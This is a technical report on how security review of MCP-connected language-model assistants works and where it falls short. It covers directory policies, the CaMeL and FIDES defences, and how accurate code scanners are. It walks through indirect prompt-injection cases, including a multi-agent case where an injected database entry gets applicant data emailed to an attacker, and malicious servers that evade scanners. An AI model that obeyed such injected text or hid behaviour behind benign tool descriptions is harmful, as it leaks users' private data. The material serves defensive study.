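# Limits of Pre-Deployment Security Review for Language Model Systems Connected to Tools

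## What a tool-connected system consists of and what a review examines

A language model on its own only produces text. Developers connect it to other software so that it can act. When the model's output contains a request to search a folder or send a message, a program carries out the request. These systems can read mail, query databases and run code. Before such a system works on real data, the organisation deploying it usually reviews its security. Companies that list the connected software in public catalogues also review security to some extent. What a reviewer can learn depends on which parts of the system exist at the time, which parts the reviewer can see, and which parts someone else can change later.

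### One request, from the user to the tool and back

A company might give its staff an office assistant with three tools, which are functions outside the model that the model can ask to have called. One searches documents, one reads mail and one sends mail. Employees type into the host, which is the application that runs the model, gives it information about the tools and carries out the calls it requests. The tools sit in MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common open standard. Under the MCP specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the host opens a separate connection to each server and keeps the servers isolated. In this example, the company installs the document-search server as a software package on each laptop, and an outside vendor runs the MCP server for mail on its own machines.

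Before an employee types, "Answer Priya's question about the March invoice," the host has connected to both servers and fetched their tool descriptions. Each description contains a tool's name, its input format and text, which together tell the model what the tool does. The host places the descriptions of all three tools in the model's input. The model does not normally see the tools' code.

The model first outputs a request to call the mail-reading tool with "Priya" as the sender. The host checks the request against its settings and forwards it to the mail server, where the tool's code runs. To open the mailbox, the code presents a credential, typically an access token that the employee granted when connecting the account. This token, rather than the tool's description, limits what the code can do with the mailbox. If the token permits both reading and sending, the reading tool's code could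 also send mail.

The server returns Priya's message, and the host adds it to the model's input. The message is now retrieved content, a term for the documents, web pages, messages and tool results that enter the input while the model works. Nobody at the company wrote or reviewed the message, and the model may follow text in it as if it were an instruction from the user. This is known as indirect prompt injection. The model then requests a document search, receives the invoice, and requests a call to the mail-sending tool with a drafted reply.

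Many hosts pause here for the employee's approval. In Anthropic's Claude applications, whether they pause depends on annotations, which are short machine-readable labels that a server's developer attaches to each tool. According to Anthropic's review criteria, a tool labeled read-only can run without confirmation of each call, while a tool labeled destructive always triggers a prompt. The last safeguard before the message is sent therefore depends on a label that the mail vendor supplied.

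### What the reviewer receives

For the office assistant, a reasonably complete file would hold the following.

| Part | What the reviewer gets | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its name and version, and the endpoint (the network address at which a provider serves it) | The model's provider |
| Host | Settings: active tools, approval rules, standing instructions to the model | The company, and the host's developer through updates |
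| Tool descriptions | Names, input formats, texts and annotations of the three tools | The publisher of the search package; the mail vendor |
| Document-search server | The package, its source code and a list of the other packages it needs | The company, when it installs a new version |
| Mail server | An address, documentation and a test account | The mail vendor |
| Credentials | The permissions that each token carries | The company's administrators and the employee |
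| Retrieved content | Sample documents and messages | Anyone who can write to the mailbox or the folders |

The samples in the last row are a poor substitute for the assistant's real mail, because most of that mail has not been written yet.

Static review means examining code, configuration, permissions and documents without running the system. Dynamic testing means running the system or one of its tools and observing what it does. Suppose the mail-sending tool adds a hidden copy to an outside address. A reviewer can find this by reading the code or, without the code, by sending a test message and checking where it went, provided the test mail system records hidden recipients. But suppose the tool adds the copy only when a message contains the word "invoice", or only after a certain date. A careful reader can find that condition in the code unless its author disguised it well, but a test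 reveals it only if the message or date happens to trigger it. Testing is more useful when the code is unavailable, and for learning how a model combines the tools, since that depends on what the model produces for a particular input.

### Local and remote servers

An MCP server can be a program on the user's own machine or a service running elsewhere. A reviewer can keep a copy of a local program but not of a remote service. The document-search package is a file, so the reviewer can save it and compute its content hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the content changes. A year later, anyone can use the hash to check whether the laptops still run the same package. Docker (2025), which maintains its own catalogue of MCP servers, similarly ties every server it builds to one specific commit, a recorded state of the source code. The saved copy may still be incomplete, because a package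 may fetch other packages during installation and a local program may pass its work to a remote service. In the latter case, the reviewer holds only the part that runs on the laptop.

The reviewer can save only what the mail server sent back. The vendor can replace the server's code between calls without changing its address, tool names or tool descriptions. A hash of the descriptions would reveal changes to their wording, but not changes to the code.

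Remote servers are easier for a directory's operator to monitor, because their traffic can pass through the operator's systems. Anthropic measures calls and error rates for listed remote servers at its own proxy, but it has no view of local servers on users' machines. The directory therefore cannot watch how local servers are used after review, even though a reviewer can preserve their code best. Error rates are also weak evidence about security, because a mail tool that secretly copies every message to a stranger may never return an error.

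### A review result as a claim in four parts

"The assistant passed review" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. A usable result names the artefacts that the reviewer examined, the date, the criteria, and the assumptions about the model and its inputs. For the office assistant it might read as follows:

> This review covers the document-search package with this content hash, the three tool descriptions as served on 5 October 2026, the attached host settings and the listed token permissions. On that date, they met two criteria: no tool does anything that its description omits, and no mail leaves without the employee's approval. The finding assumes that the system uses the named model version and receives messages and documents like those in the sample.

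Each part can fail separately. If the vendor rewrites the mail server, the finding still describes the system as it was on 5 October, but not the system now in use. This is an example of drift, which is any change in a tool, its description, its dependencies or its behaviour after its review. In model substitution, the provider serves a different model from the one it advertised or the company reviewed, so the assumption about the model fails even though no tool has changed. A message written to steer the model falls outside the assumed inputs even on the first day. The criteria can also change. Anthropic (2026) requires software in its directories to comply with its policy, including future changes, so an unaltered tool can meet the rules one month and break them the next.

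### What three directories check

Anthropic's directory lists MCP servers as connectors. OpenAI's directory for ChatGPT and Codex lists plugins, which are packages that can include a connection to an MCP server. The protocol's maintainers run the official MCP Registry. A registry is a public catalogue where people find and install MCP servers or other tool packages. The MCP Registry differs in kind from the two company directories. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores metadata, such as a server's name, where to find it and how to start it, and leaves code scanning to package registries like npm and PyPI and to the marketplaces that use its entries.

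**Materials.** A developer who submits a remote server to Anthropic provides its address, which the portal uses to read the server's tools, along with documentation, a privacy policy, the main use cases, data-handling details and seven policy acknowledgements. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* lists more material on behaviour: five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, a video walkthrough and, where users must sign in, a test account with sample data. Neither list includes a remote server's source code. Static review of the mail vendor's server at either company therefore covers descriptions and documents, and reviewers learn about its code only by calling the server.

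Anthropic's policy requires tool descriptions to match what the tools do, and it bans hidden or encoded instructions as well as directions to fetch further behavioural instructions from outside. Its criteria also exclude any tool that mixes reading with writing, so the mail vendor could not offer one "mail" tool with a setting for read or send. Separate tools are also useful in practice because Claude's confirmation rule applies to a tool as a whole.

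The companies define the labels somewhat differently. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* counts a tool as destructive if it can cause an irreversible outcome, such as sending a message that the sender cannot take back. Anthropic's criteria reserve the label for tools that "modify or delete data", so it is less clear whether a mail-sending tool qualifies. OpenAI has another label for tools that reach the public internet or open-ended outside parties, which does not apply to a tool confined to a private account. Under that definition, a mail-reading tool would correctly count as closed, but this classification would give no warning that the mail it retrieves can contain text from any stranger who has the address.

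A program can easily spot a missing annotation, and Anthropic attributes 30% of rejections to missing annotations. This figure does not measure how many of the annotations developers supplied were wrong.

**Behaviour.** After submission, Anthropic scans a server automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. Some listings go on to Verified review, in which reviewers run a functional test of each tool. Listings are escalated when an automatic assessment flags the connector as highly useful to Claude users, so an obscure connector with wide powers over a mailbox may never get a Verified review. OpenAI states only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews". Its published reasons for rejection are more informative: test cases that give wrong results, tools that return kinds of personal data missing from the privacy policy, and labels that do not fit the behaviour.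 However, the developer writes the test cases and rehearses them on the test account before submitting. Passing them is good evidence that the tool does its advertised job, but it does little to rule out other behaviour.

**Identity.** OpenAI requires developers to prove that they control a server's domain by placing a token on it or on an eligible parent domain. Anthropic requires no such technical proof, but its policy obliges developers to verify that they own or control the addresses their software connects to. The official registry checks that a publisher controls a server's listed name but not its remote address, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. Several publishers can therefore list the same address under different names. For example, an entry called "com.example/mail" proves that its publisher controls example.com, but does not establish who runs the server that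 will receive the mail.

None of the three offers its listing as a guarantee of security. Anthropic describes a Verified connector as one that met the policy "at the time of review" and adds that verification is not a security audit, but in an earlier version of the page, Anthropic's *Connector verification*, it said it reviewed such connectors "for quality and security". The registry's maintainers promise the least. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work, but not servers with security vulnerabilities, and they tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The registry's terms of use (Model Context Protocol, 2025), which took effect in September 2025, disclaim any guarantee of safety and recommend that users evaluate each server themselves.

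### What happens when a listed tool changes

The rules for later changes depend mostly on where the changed thing is stored.

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Official MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool on a remote server | Available without resubmission | Unavailable until it passes automated checks | No new entry needed |
| New wording of a tool description on a remote server | Takes effect without resubmission | Old wording stays in use until the new one passes | No new entry needed |
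| New code behind the same description on a remote server | Takes effect on deployment | Takes effect on deployment | Takes effect on deployment |
| New files in a package | Anthropic scans each new version of a plugin | Developer uploads a new package for review | Publisher adds an entry with a new version number |

Anthropic handles changes to its two kinds of listing differently. When a developer changes a plugin's files, Anthropic repeats the validation and security scan of the first submission, and the directory keeps serving the last published version if the new one fails. A developer can change a remote server's tools without a new submission. *Manage your listing after publishing*, an earlier version of this guidance, called such a server "a live API" and stated that it had no scheduled re-review. The April 2026 policy mentions "initial and ongoing reviews" but sets no interval for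 them. A reviewer must approve edits to the public listing, such as a new tagline, but the mail vendor could rewrite the tool that sends mail without approval.

OpenAI goes further for descriptions. It scans published servers daily, compares their tools with the approved definitions and holds back any changed definition that fails its checks. Calls still go to the developer's live server. OpenAI says that it keeps "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and that changes to the server take effect before a scan can find them. Until a scan finds a change, or while a check holds an update back, the model may be working from an approved description of code that the developer has already replaced.

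According to the Model Context Protocol documentation on versioning, a publisher in the official registry cannot edit a version's metadata after publishing it, apart from a status field, and has to issue a new version instead. This helps with reviewing the document-search package, because its entry can point to one numbered release that a reviewer can download and compare. The mail server's entry permanently records an address, but the vendor can still change the software running at that address.

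## What can be proved from code and documents without running the system

The company cannot read the mail vendor's code, but before the first message arrives it can still prove that its assistant is unable to do certain things. Such proofs are possible where ordinary code that the reviewer can read sits between the model's output and the rest of the world.

### Upper bounds on what the system can do

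Suppose all mail from the assistant has to pass through a gateway on the company's own mail system. The gateway compares each recipient's address with the domain example.com and discards the message if any address is outside that domain. Since every message must pass this check, no output of the model can send mail to another domain. This argument doesn't depend on how the model chooses its words, so it holds even if a hostile email misleads the model or the provider substitutes another model.

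Code that restricts email to example.com addresses sets an upper bound on what the system can do, without predicting what it will do. The bound depends on three assumptions. First, the code must enforce the restriction correctly, which includes checking the copy and blind-copy fields and treating "example.com.attacker.net" as an outside domain. Second, the configuration must stay the same, since an administrator who adds a partner's domain for one project allows any message to be sent there. Third, the system must have no other way to send data out.

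The last assumption is the hardest to establish for the office assistant. The mail vendor's server handles message text on the vendor's machines and could pass it to anyone without sending an email. The document-search package could open a network connection from the laptop. An employee at example.com may have set up automatic forwarding to a private account. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) also counts the system's own replies as exits, so a public chat needs different rules from one restricted to staff.

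A bound on a system's behavior can also be correct but too loose to help. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox, which restricts a program at the operating-system level. If the sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still cause the system to send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

### Why analysis programs overstate or miss behaviour

A reviewer can settle the gateway's rule by reading it, but a tool may run to thousands of lines, and no program can correctly determine for every tool whether it ever mails an outsider. To see why, take any program P that sends no mail, and build a tool that runs P and then mails an outsider. The tool sends its message if and only if P finishes. A perfect analyser could therefore determine whether any such P finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Rice's theorem, from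 Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this result. It states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of their behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack.

The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, not its text, so a tool can still easily check whether the code contains a call to a mail function. It also rules out a single method for all programs, not a proof about one particular program, so the argument about the gateway stands. But a general analyser must sometimes give a wrong answer or none. If it treats every branch as possible, it will warn about a mail-sending branch that can never run. If it reports only the paths it can trace with confidence, it will miss others.

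Real analysers often both miss vulnerabilities and raise false warnings. *Agent Audit* (Zhang and Nian, 2026) presents an analyser that examines Python tool code, exposed credentials, configuration files and MCP permissions. On a small benchmark, it missed 2 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false warnings. Agent software is hard to trace this way. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes links that are hidden by tool wrappers, functions that a program registers only while running, and remote MCP tools. For the office assistant's mail server, tracing stops at a network address.

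### Why the model adds a further difficulty

A reviewer can find the condition under which an ordinary mail program sends a message, because a programmer wrote it into the code, but the assistant's host contains no such condition. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reduces the host's loop, which queries the model and runs the tools it requests, to a few lines.

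The code calls the model in a loop, as a single function that takes text and returns either a tool request or an answer. Which tool the model requests next depends on its weights (the numbers produced by training) and on text that will arrive later. Neither is in the code under review. Having the weights would not help much, because nobody has a method for deriving from them what a large model will request after every possible message.

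A reviewer who wants to miss nothing must assume that the model can call any tool after any other, with any arguments the input format accepts. For an office assistant that can read and send email, this includes reading the whole mailbox and sending it to a stranger. The model may never do this, but the host's code does not prevent it.

### Safe tools in an unsafe combination

The mail-reading tool returns an employee's messages to that employee's own assistant. The mail-sending tool transmits the text it receives and has no access to secrets. Both can meet their specifications, but a model connected to both can send the mailbox's contents to any address, and strangers can email it instructions to do so. A reviewer who examines the tools one at a time never tests whether private data can reach outsiders, because that depends on how the tools are used together. Anthropic's rule that reading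 and writing belong in separate tools makes confirmation easier, but it doesn't prevent the model from combining them.

Checking combinations of tools instead quickly becomes impractical. A system with n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the office assistant has 3 and a system with 30 tools has 435. Order also matters, because reading and then sending differs from sending and then reading, so the larger system has 870 ordered pairs. It also has 4,060 sets of three tools and more than a billion sets of two or more, not counting repeated calls or different arguments.

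Reviewers can avoid most of this counting by classifying individual tools instead of combinations, recording whether each tool returns private data, whether it brings in text from outsiders and whether it sends data out. Thirty records are enough to identify every risky pair. However, the result overstates the danger. If 12 tools return private data and 5 send data out, they produce 60 warnings, many for combinations that staff need every day. More selective methods exist. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions AgentRaft, an analyser that maps calls across tools to detect excessive data exposure. These methods also depend on correct information about each tool.

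### Time of check and time of use

Even a correct check applies only to what was checked, at the time it was checked. A program has a "time of check to time of use" flaw when it checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program then acts as if it still held. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) applies this definition, taken from Bishop and Dilger's 1996 work on file access, to the interval between two tool calls. In the office assistant, an employee might approve a message to "Priya" just before someone changes Priya's email address in the address book. If the mail tool looks up the address only when it sends, the message goes to an address the employee never approved.

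Lilienthal and Hong examined the tool calls that solve 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking work that other researchers built to test prompt injection. In 56 of the tasks, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed in between. These are opportunities for attack rather than successful attacks. In the messaging environment, the time available for such a change averaged 1.70 seconds, and merging the two calls into one operation reduced it to 0.07 seconds. Web pages offer a more practical opening because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a later study that found exploitable gaps of this type in ten open-source browser agents.

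The same experiment gives a rare measurement of how well a reviewer can find these gaps from tool descriptions alone. Lilienthal and Hong had GPT-4o read the descriptions and mark every ordered pair of tools that could form such a gap. A monitor using these marks caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it followed the benchmark's reference solutions, and 14% when it followed the agent's own plans. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the poor result mainly to missing context: the user's request and the agent's plan, neither of which exists when a reviewer reads the descriptions. A newer model might mark the pairs better, but it would still lack that context.

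The gap between check and use also exists between review and deployment, where it lasts weeks or months instead of seconds. A proof about version A of the document-search package depends on A's code. If the laptops run version B, the proof is still valid but does not apply to them, even if B differs only in the one line that used to refuse outside connections. To ensure that the proof still applies, the host must check that the package's content hash matches the reviewed version's each time it starts the package. The company cannot hash the mail vendor's remote code, so for that code it can rely only on limits that its own code enforces when an action is taken, as the gateway does.

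### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the mail

The gateway is a crude instrument, because it also stops the assistant from answering customers. Several research groups have looked for finer limits that still do not depend on the model resisting bad instructions. The best known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. It develops Simon Willison's proposal of 2023 to divide the work between one model that plans and another that reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its operation in *CaMeLoT*:

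1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no untrusted retrieved content. It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, a program that carries out other programs, executes the plan and calls the tools. It keeps their results in variables, and the privileged model does not see the contents.
3. When the plan needs something from a text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer in another variable.
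4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit these records.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary Python code examines the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

For the request about the March invoice, the plan might fetch Priya's message, extract her question, search the documents, draft a reply and send it to her. Suppose the message also contains an instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The plan has no such step and the message cannot add one, but the message can still corrupt the values that pass through the plan. For example, the quarantined model might return "payroll" as the search term, which would put salaries in the reply to Priya. To prevent this, the policy check blocks the reply if Priya is not among the file's permitted readers.

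*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the first part of this guarantee control-flow integrity. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and the plan fixes which sequences of tool calls are possible. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's branches the interpreter takes, but it cannot add a new one. A reviewer can read the code for the interpreter and the policies before deployment, but not the plans, because the privileged model writes a new one for every request.

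Nikolaou and colleagues do part of the checking after the plan is written but before it runs. Their software translates the plan into a finite set of states and transitions, and a program called a model checker then examines every path through them for violations. The company's criterion that no mail leaves without approval would become a rule that approval comes before sending on every path. This is possible despite Rice's theorem because the checker works on a simplified version of the plan, in which a loop may repeat any number of times. Because of this simplification, it rejects some safe plans. The method could express 22 of the 28 security policies that CaMeL uses for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only while the system runs, such as who can read a shared file at the time.

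### Information-flow tracking

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a related system called FIDES, which attaches two labels to each piece of data. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data, and the integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted. When the system combines data, only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Priya may read one document and Ben, Priya and Dev may read another, only Ben and Priya may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

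Two rules then govern tool calls. The system may take a consequential action only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. It may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. FIDES checks both rules in ordinary code before the call.

However, one untrusted email in the conversation causes everything the model outputs afterwards to be labeled untrusted, and the system can then do very little. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does. It can also ask a quarantined model for an answer in a narrow format, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. An attacker who writes the email can still make that answer false, but can pass only one bit through it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists how to relax labels safely and the extra running time as unsolved problems of the whole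 approach.

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data cannot flow directly into anything an unauthorised person can see. The proof does not cover what an outsider can infer from the system's choices. For example, if the assistant writes to Ben only when a confidential file mentions a merger, he can learn of the merger from the message's arrival. Costa and colleagues say that ruling out such indirect flows would essentially prohibit any publicly visible action after the system has read something confidential.

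The proof also depends on knowing what each tool reads and writes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the common assumption in this line of work that the user, the planning model and the tools' code are trusted. A mail server that secretly copies messages to a stranger violates this assumption, and FIDES would not detect the copying. These designs protect trustworthy tools from harmful data, but the company still has to find out by other means whether its tools are trustworthy.

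### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo using GPT-4o and counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. FIDES allowed 21 without its policy checks and none with them. With the same policies, the ordinary agent also allowed none, but it completed only 20% of the messaging tasks, compared with 47.6% for FIDES.

The following table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack. The figures for CaMeL come from Peters-Gill and colleagues, who split the work among several agents and gave each its own copy of CaMeL with no policies. They tested this setup on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, and on their own multi-agent version of AgentDojo.

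| Design and model | Tasks | Without the design | With the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, office | 75.0 | 59.0 |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, travel | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, banking | 98.8 | 52.5 |
| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, messaging | 93.3 | 47.6 |
| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | AgentDojo, multi-agent | 78.4 | 38.1 |
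| CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | AgentDojo, multi-agent | 86.6 | 73.2 |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.5 | AssetOpsBench | 87.5 | 82.1 |
| CaMeL, Claude Fable 5 | AssetOpsBench | 88.4 | 67.0 |

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with "comparable task performance", which fits these results poorly. The description may be fair for GPT-5.5 on the maintenance tasks, but not for GPT-4.1. Better models generally lose less performance. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Claude Fable 5 is an exception on the maintenance tasks, where it lost 21 points.

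Better models are unlikely to eliminate all of the loss. Peters-Gill and colleagues trace most failures to plans fixed before the system has seen any data, because it then cannot add a step when a result requires one. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Policies also cause additional refusals. CaMeL completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with its policies and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

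### When protected agents work together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the composition problem recurs when protected agents are combined. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent messages, and an orchestrator passed work between them. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A database entry contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

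The first two plans did not change. The database agent fetched the records and the orchestrator had them summarised, and neither planning model received the injected instruction. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planning model therefore received the instruction and added an email to the plan. The applicants' data went to the attacker even though all three agents had kept their individual guarantees.

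Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted data source lacks control-flow integrity as a whole if agents can pass tool results on in their requests. But the attacks in their benchmark rarely succeeded: averaged over five models, 12.9% worked without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate copy of it in each agent. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and uses an interpreter that refuses any instruction containing tool results. With this remedy, no attack succeeded in 949 attempts per model, but the share of tasks completed fell again, from 73.2% to 66.0% for GPT-5.5 on the multi-agent AgentDojo.

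The remedy extends CaMeL's interpreter, which has a known defect. Garby and colleagues noticed that the interpreter can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, and Peters-Gill and colleagues accept this critique. This can happen when the program skips a branch that would have changed the value. The argument for the design depends on the interpreter tracking such cases, so a reviewer has to verify the implementation as well as the argument.

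### Wrong actions that the rules permit

Under all these designs, an action can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. Costa and colleagues describe an email that instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The assistant sends the empty summary to the right person, using the right tool, and breaks no rule. An attacker could do more damage with a message that makes the assistant quote a false bank account number to Priya. The gateway, CaMeL's plan and FIDES's two rules would all allow this reply, because Priya works at example.com, the plan includes a reply to her, and she is allowed to read everything in the reply.

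An agent can also make mistakes without an attacker. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the untrusted transaction descriptions, and the model changed the password because one amount was large, without looking at any description. Costa and colleagues note that this violated no policy.

A company can tighten the rules, for instance by requiring that the text of a message also come only from trusted sources, but then the assistant could no longer quote an incoming email in its replies, which is much of its job. Defenders of these designs can fairly answer that a false account number sent to one colleague is a smaller problem than a mailbox sent to a stranger, and that their rules prevent the second. The company has to run the system to estimate how often the assistant gives Priya the wrong account number, because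 that depends on the model and on the mail it receives.

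## How accurate static scanners are when their verdicts are checked

CaMeL and FIDES assume that tools behave as described, so the company still has to examine the document-search package itself. Few reviewers have time to read every line of a tool's code, and the operator of a directory with thousands of entries certainly doesn't. Most reviewers therefore start with a scanner, a program that examines a tool's files and prints warnings.

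Researchers measure a scanner's accuracy in two ways. They can check a sample of its verdicts by hand, which gives its precision (the share of its warnings that are correct) and its miss rate (the share of items it passed that contain a problem). Or they can run it on tools whose faults they already know, which gives its detection rate (the share of bad tools it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless tools it flags). A scanner that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the detection and false-alarm rates mean little unless read together.

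### Three kinds of scanner

The simplest scanners search files for particular sequences of characters, such as the name of a function that passes a command to the operating system. This pattern matching is fast enough to cover a whole registry. Good rules skip comments and example passwords, but they do not check what a matching line does in the rest of the program.

A data-flow analyser parses the code and follows values through it. In the document-search package, the search term comes from the model, so the analyser marks it as untrusted. It follows the term through assignments and function calls, and raises a warning if the term can reach a dangerous operation, such as an operating-system command, without passing a check. Each programming language needs its own parser, and the analyser cannot follow a value through a call when it cannot determine which function is being called.

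Other scanners give the code, the tool descriptions or the written instructions to a language model and ask whether they are dangerous. The model can compare what a tool does with its stated purpose and assess plain English instructions, which have no data flow to trace. However, it may give different verdicts on the same file, and there is no rule behind a verdict for a reviewer to inspect. Many products combine two or all three methods.

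### A hand-labeled sample from the MCP Registry

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the official MCP Registry in August 2026 and ran 31 patterns over the source code of 14,353 servers. The patterns covered eight classes of problem and produced 4,719 findings. Kraishan then labeled 414 items by hand: 42 findings from each of seven classes, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. The eighth class, hidden instructions in tool descriptions, had no findings to label.

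| Class of problem | Correct warnings out of 42 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency: the tool does not fix the version of another package it uses | 39 | 0.93 |
| Token passthrough: the server forwards a caller's credential to another service | 33 | 0.79 |
| Unauthenticated exposure: the server accepts network connections without a sign-in | 30 | 0.71 |
| Unvalidated fetch: the server opens addresses without checking them | 30 | 0.71 |
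| Insecure handling of secrets | 16 | 0.38 |
| Ambient authority: the tool has broader permissions than it needs | 10 | 0.24 |
| Command injection: outside text can become part of an operating-system command | 7 | 0.17 |

Overall, 165 of the 294 warnings were correct, a pooled precision of 0.56. This figure weights every class equally, although the scanner reported unauthenticated exposure on 1,373 servers and command injection on only 152. Weighting each class by the number of servers it appeared on gives a precision of about 0.68. For a reviewer assessing one warning, the precision for its class is more useful than either average.

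One person assigned all the labels and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so a second rater might have found somewhat higher accuracy. But the differences between classes are too large to be explained by one rater's judgment. Kraishan's correction for false alarms lowered the share of servers in the registry with at least one high-severity problem from 11.1% in the raw output to about 7.6%. For command injection alone, the share fell from 1.06% to 0.18%.

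### Why precision depends on the kind of problem

A dependency is unpinned if the file names a package without fixing its version. The evidence is all on one line, so pattern matching is nearly enough to detect it.

Command injection is different because the same line of code can be harmless or dangerous depending on code that may be in another file. Suppose the document-search package contains a line that passes a variable to the operating system as a command. If the variable always holds the name of the same file-conversion program, the line is harmless. If it contains a file name that the model supplied, someone who can influence the model may be able to run commands on the laptop. Ambient authority is hard to judge for the same reason, because a permission that covers everything does little harm if code elsewhere narrows it.

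Kraishan recommends confirming command-injection and ambient-authority warnings with data-flow analysis, which traces values through the code, before a person reviews them. Warnings about unpinned dependencies and token passthrough are reliable enough to use in automatic checks. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines data-flow analysis with a test that runs the server to confirm each suspected flaw. It reports no false alarms on servers with no known flaw of the kind the tool looks for, so the result covers that family of flaws and not malicious code in general.

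Language models make a related mistake when they are given only part of the evidence. According to *VIPER-MCP*, Cisco's AI Defense scanner wrongly labeled legitimately powerful tools unsafe because its model used their descriptions and not their code. A description of a tool that deletes files sounds dangerous even if the code checks which files it deletes.

### Problems in files that raised no warning

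Of the 120 unflagged files, 2 contained a real problem, token passthrough in both cases. This is a miss rate of 1.7% (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 5.9%).

The rate applies to a very large number of files, since at least 244,000 of the 248,817 the scanner examined raised no warning. If the 120 are typical, about 4,100 of the passed files contain a problem, with a confidence interval of about 1,200 to 14,400. The scanner may therefore have missed more problems than it found. Kraishan reports that the scanner caught 94% to 100% of the real problems in each class within the labeled sample, but most of that sample consisted of flagged findings, and Kraishan notes that the data cannot establish the rate for the whole registry.

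The labels also followed written rules that covered only the classes in the catalogue, so a file that secretly copied mail to a stranger by a method outside those classes would have counted as clean.

### Tests on deliberately bad servers

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tests the researchers' own toolkit on nine servers that other developers had deliberately made vulnerable. The toolkit's static part searches for keywords and patterns, and its dynamic part runs the server in a sandbox, sends it hostile inputs and records the files, processes and network connections it opens. The static part flagged both Python servers and none of the seven JavaScript servers, while the dynamic part flagged all nine.

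The tool scored zero out of seven because its static analyser did not support JavaScript. Other static scanners do, including the one in the registry census, so the result does not show that static analysis fails on JavaScript. A company can avoid such a gap by checking which languages a scanner supports and, above all, by making sure that the report never lists "not analysed" as "no findings".

There is also some reason to doubt the nine out of nine result. Five of the JavaScript servers got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their faults ranged from outdated packages to a misleading name. The score may largely reflect things most running servers do. Huang and colleagues included no harmless servers in this test, so it cannot show whether the dynamic part would have passed one.

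Even a perfectly engineered static scanner would have limits. Rice's theorem would still apply to it, and it could not examine the mail vendor's code or instructions that a tool downloads after the review.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) ran Cisco's MCP scanner, using only pattern matching, on the tool lists that servers advertised in 1,907 sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the tampered cases and 16.3% of the others, so a warning carried practically no information. It missed injected instructions in unfamiliar wording, which a better scanner might catch. It also missed changes made only in the code, which no scanner could detect from the tool list.

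*When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested scanners on 120 malicious servers assembled from a small set of ready-made parts, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. mcp-scan, which analyses tool descriptions and the flow of information between tools, detected only 4 servers, all with malicious descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard, which used GPT-4o to read the code and configuration, was better at detecting malicious code than deceptive text. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code and seven of the ten with malicious tool code, but only two of the ten whose tools returned misleading output and none of the ten whose own name or description was deceptive.

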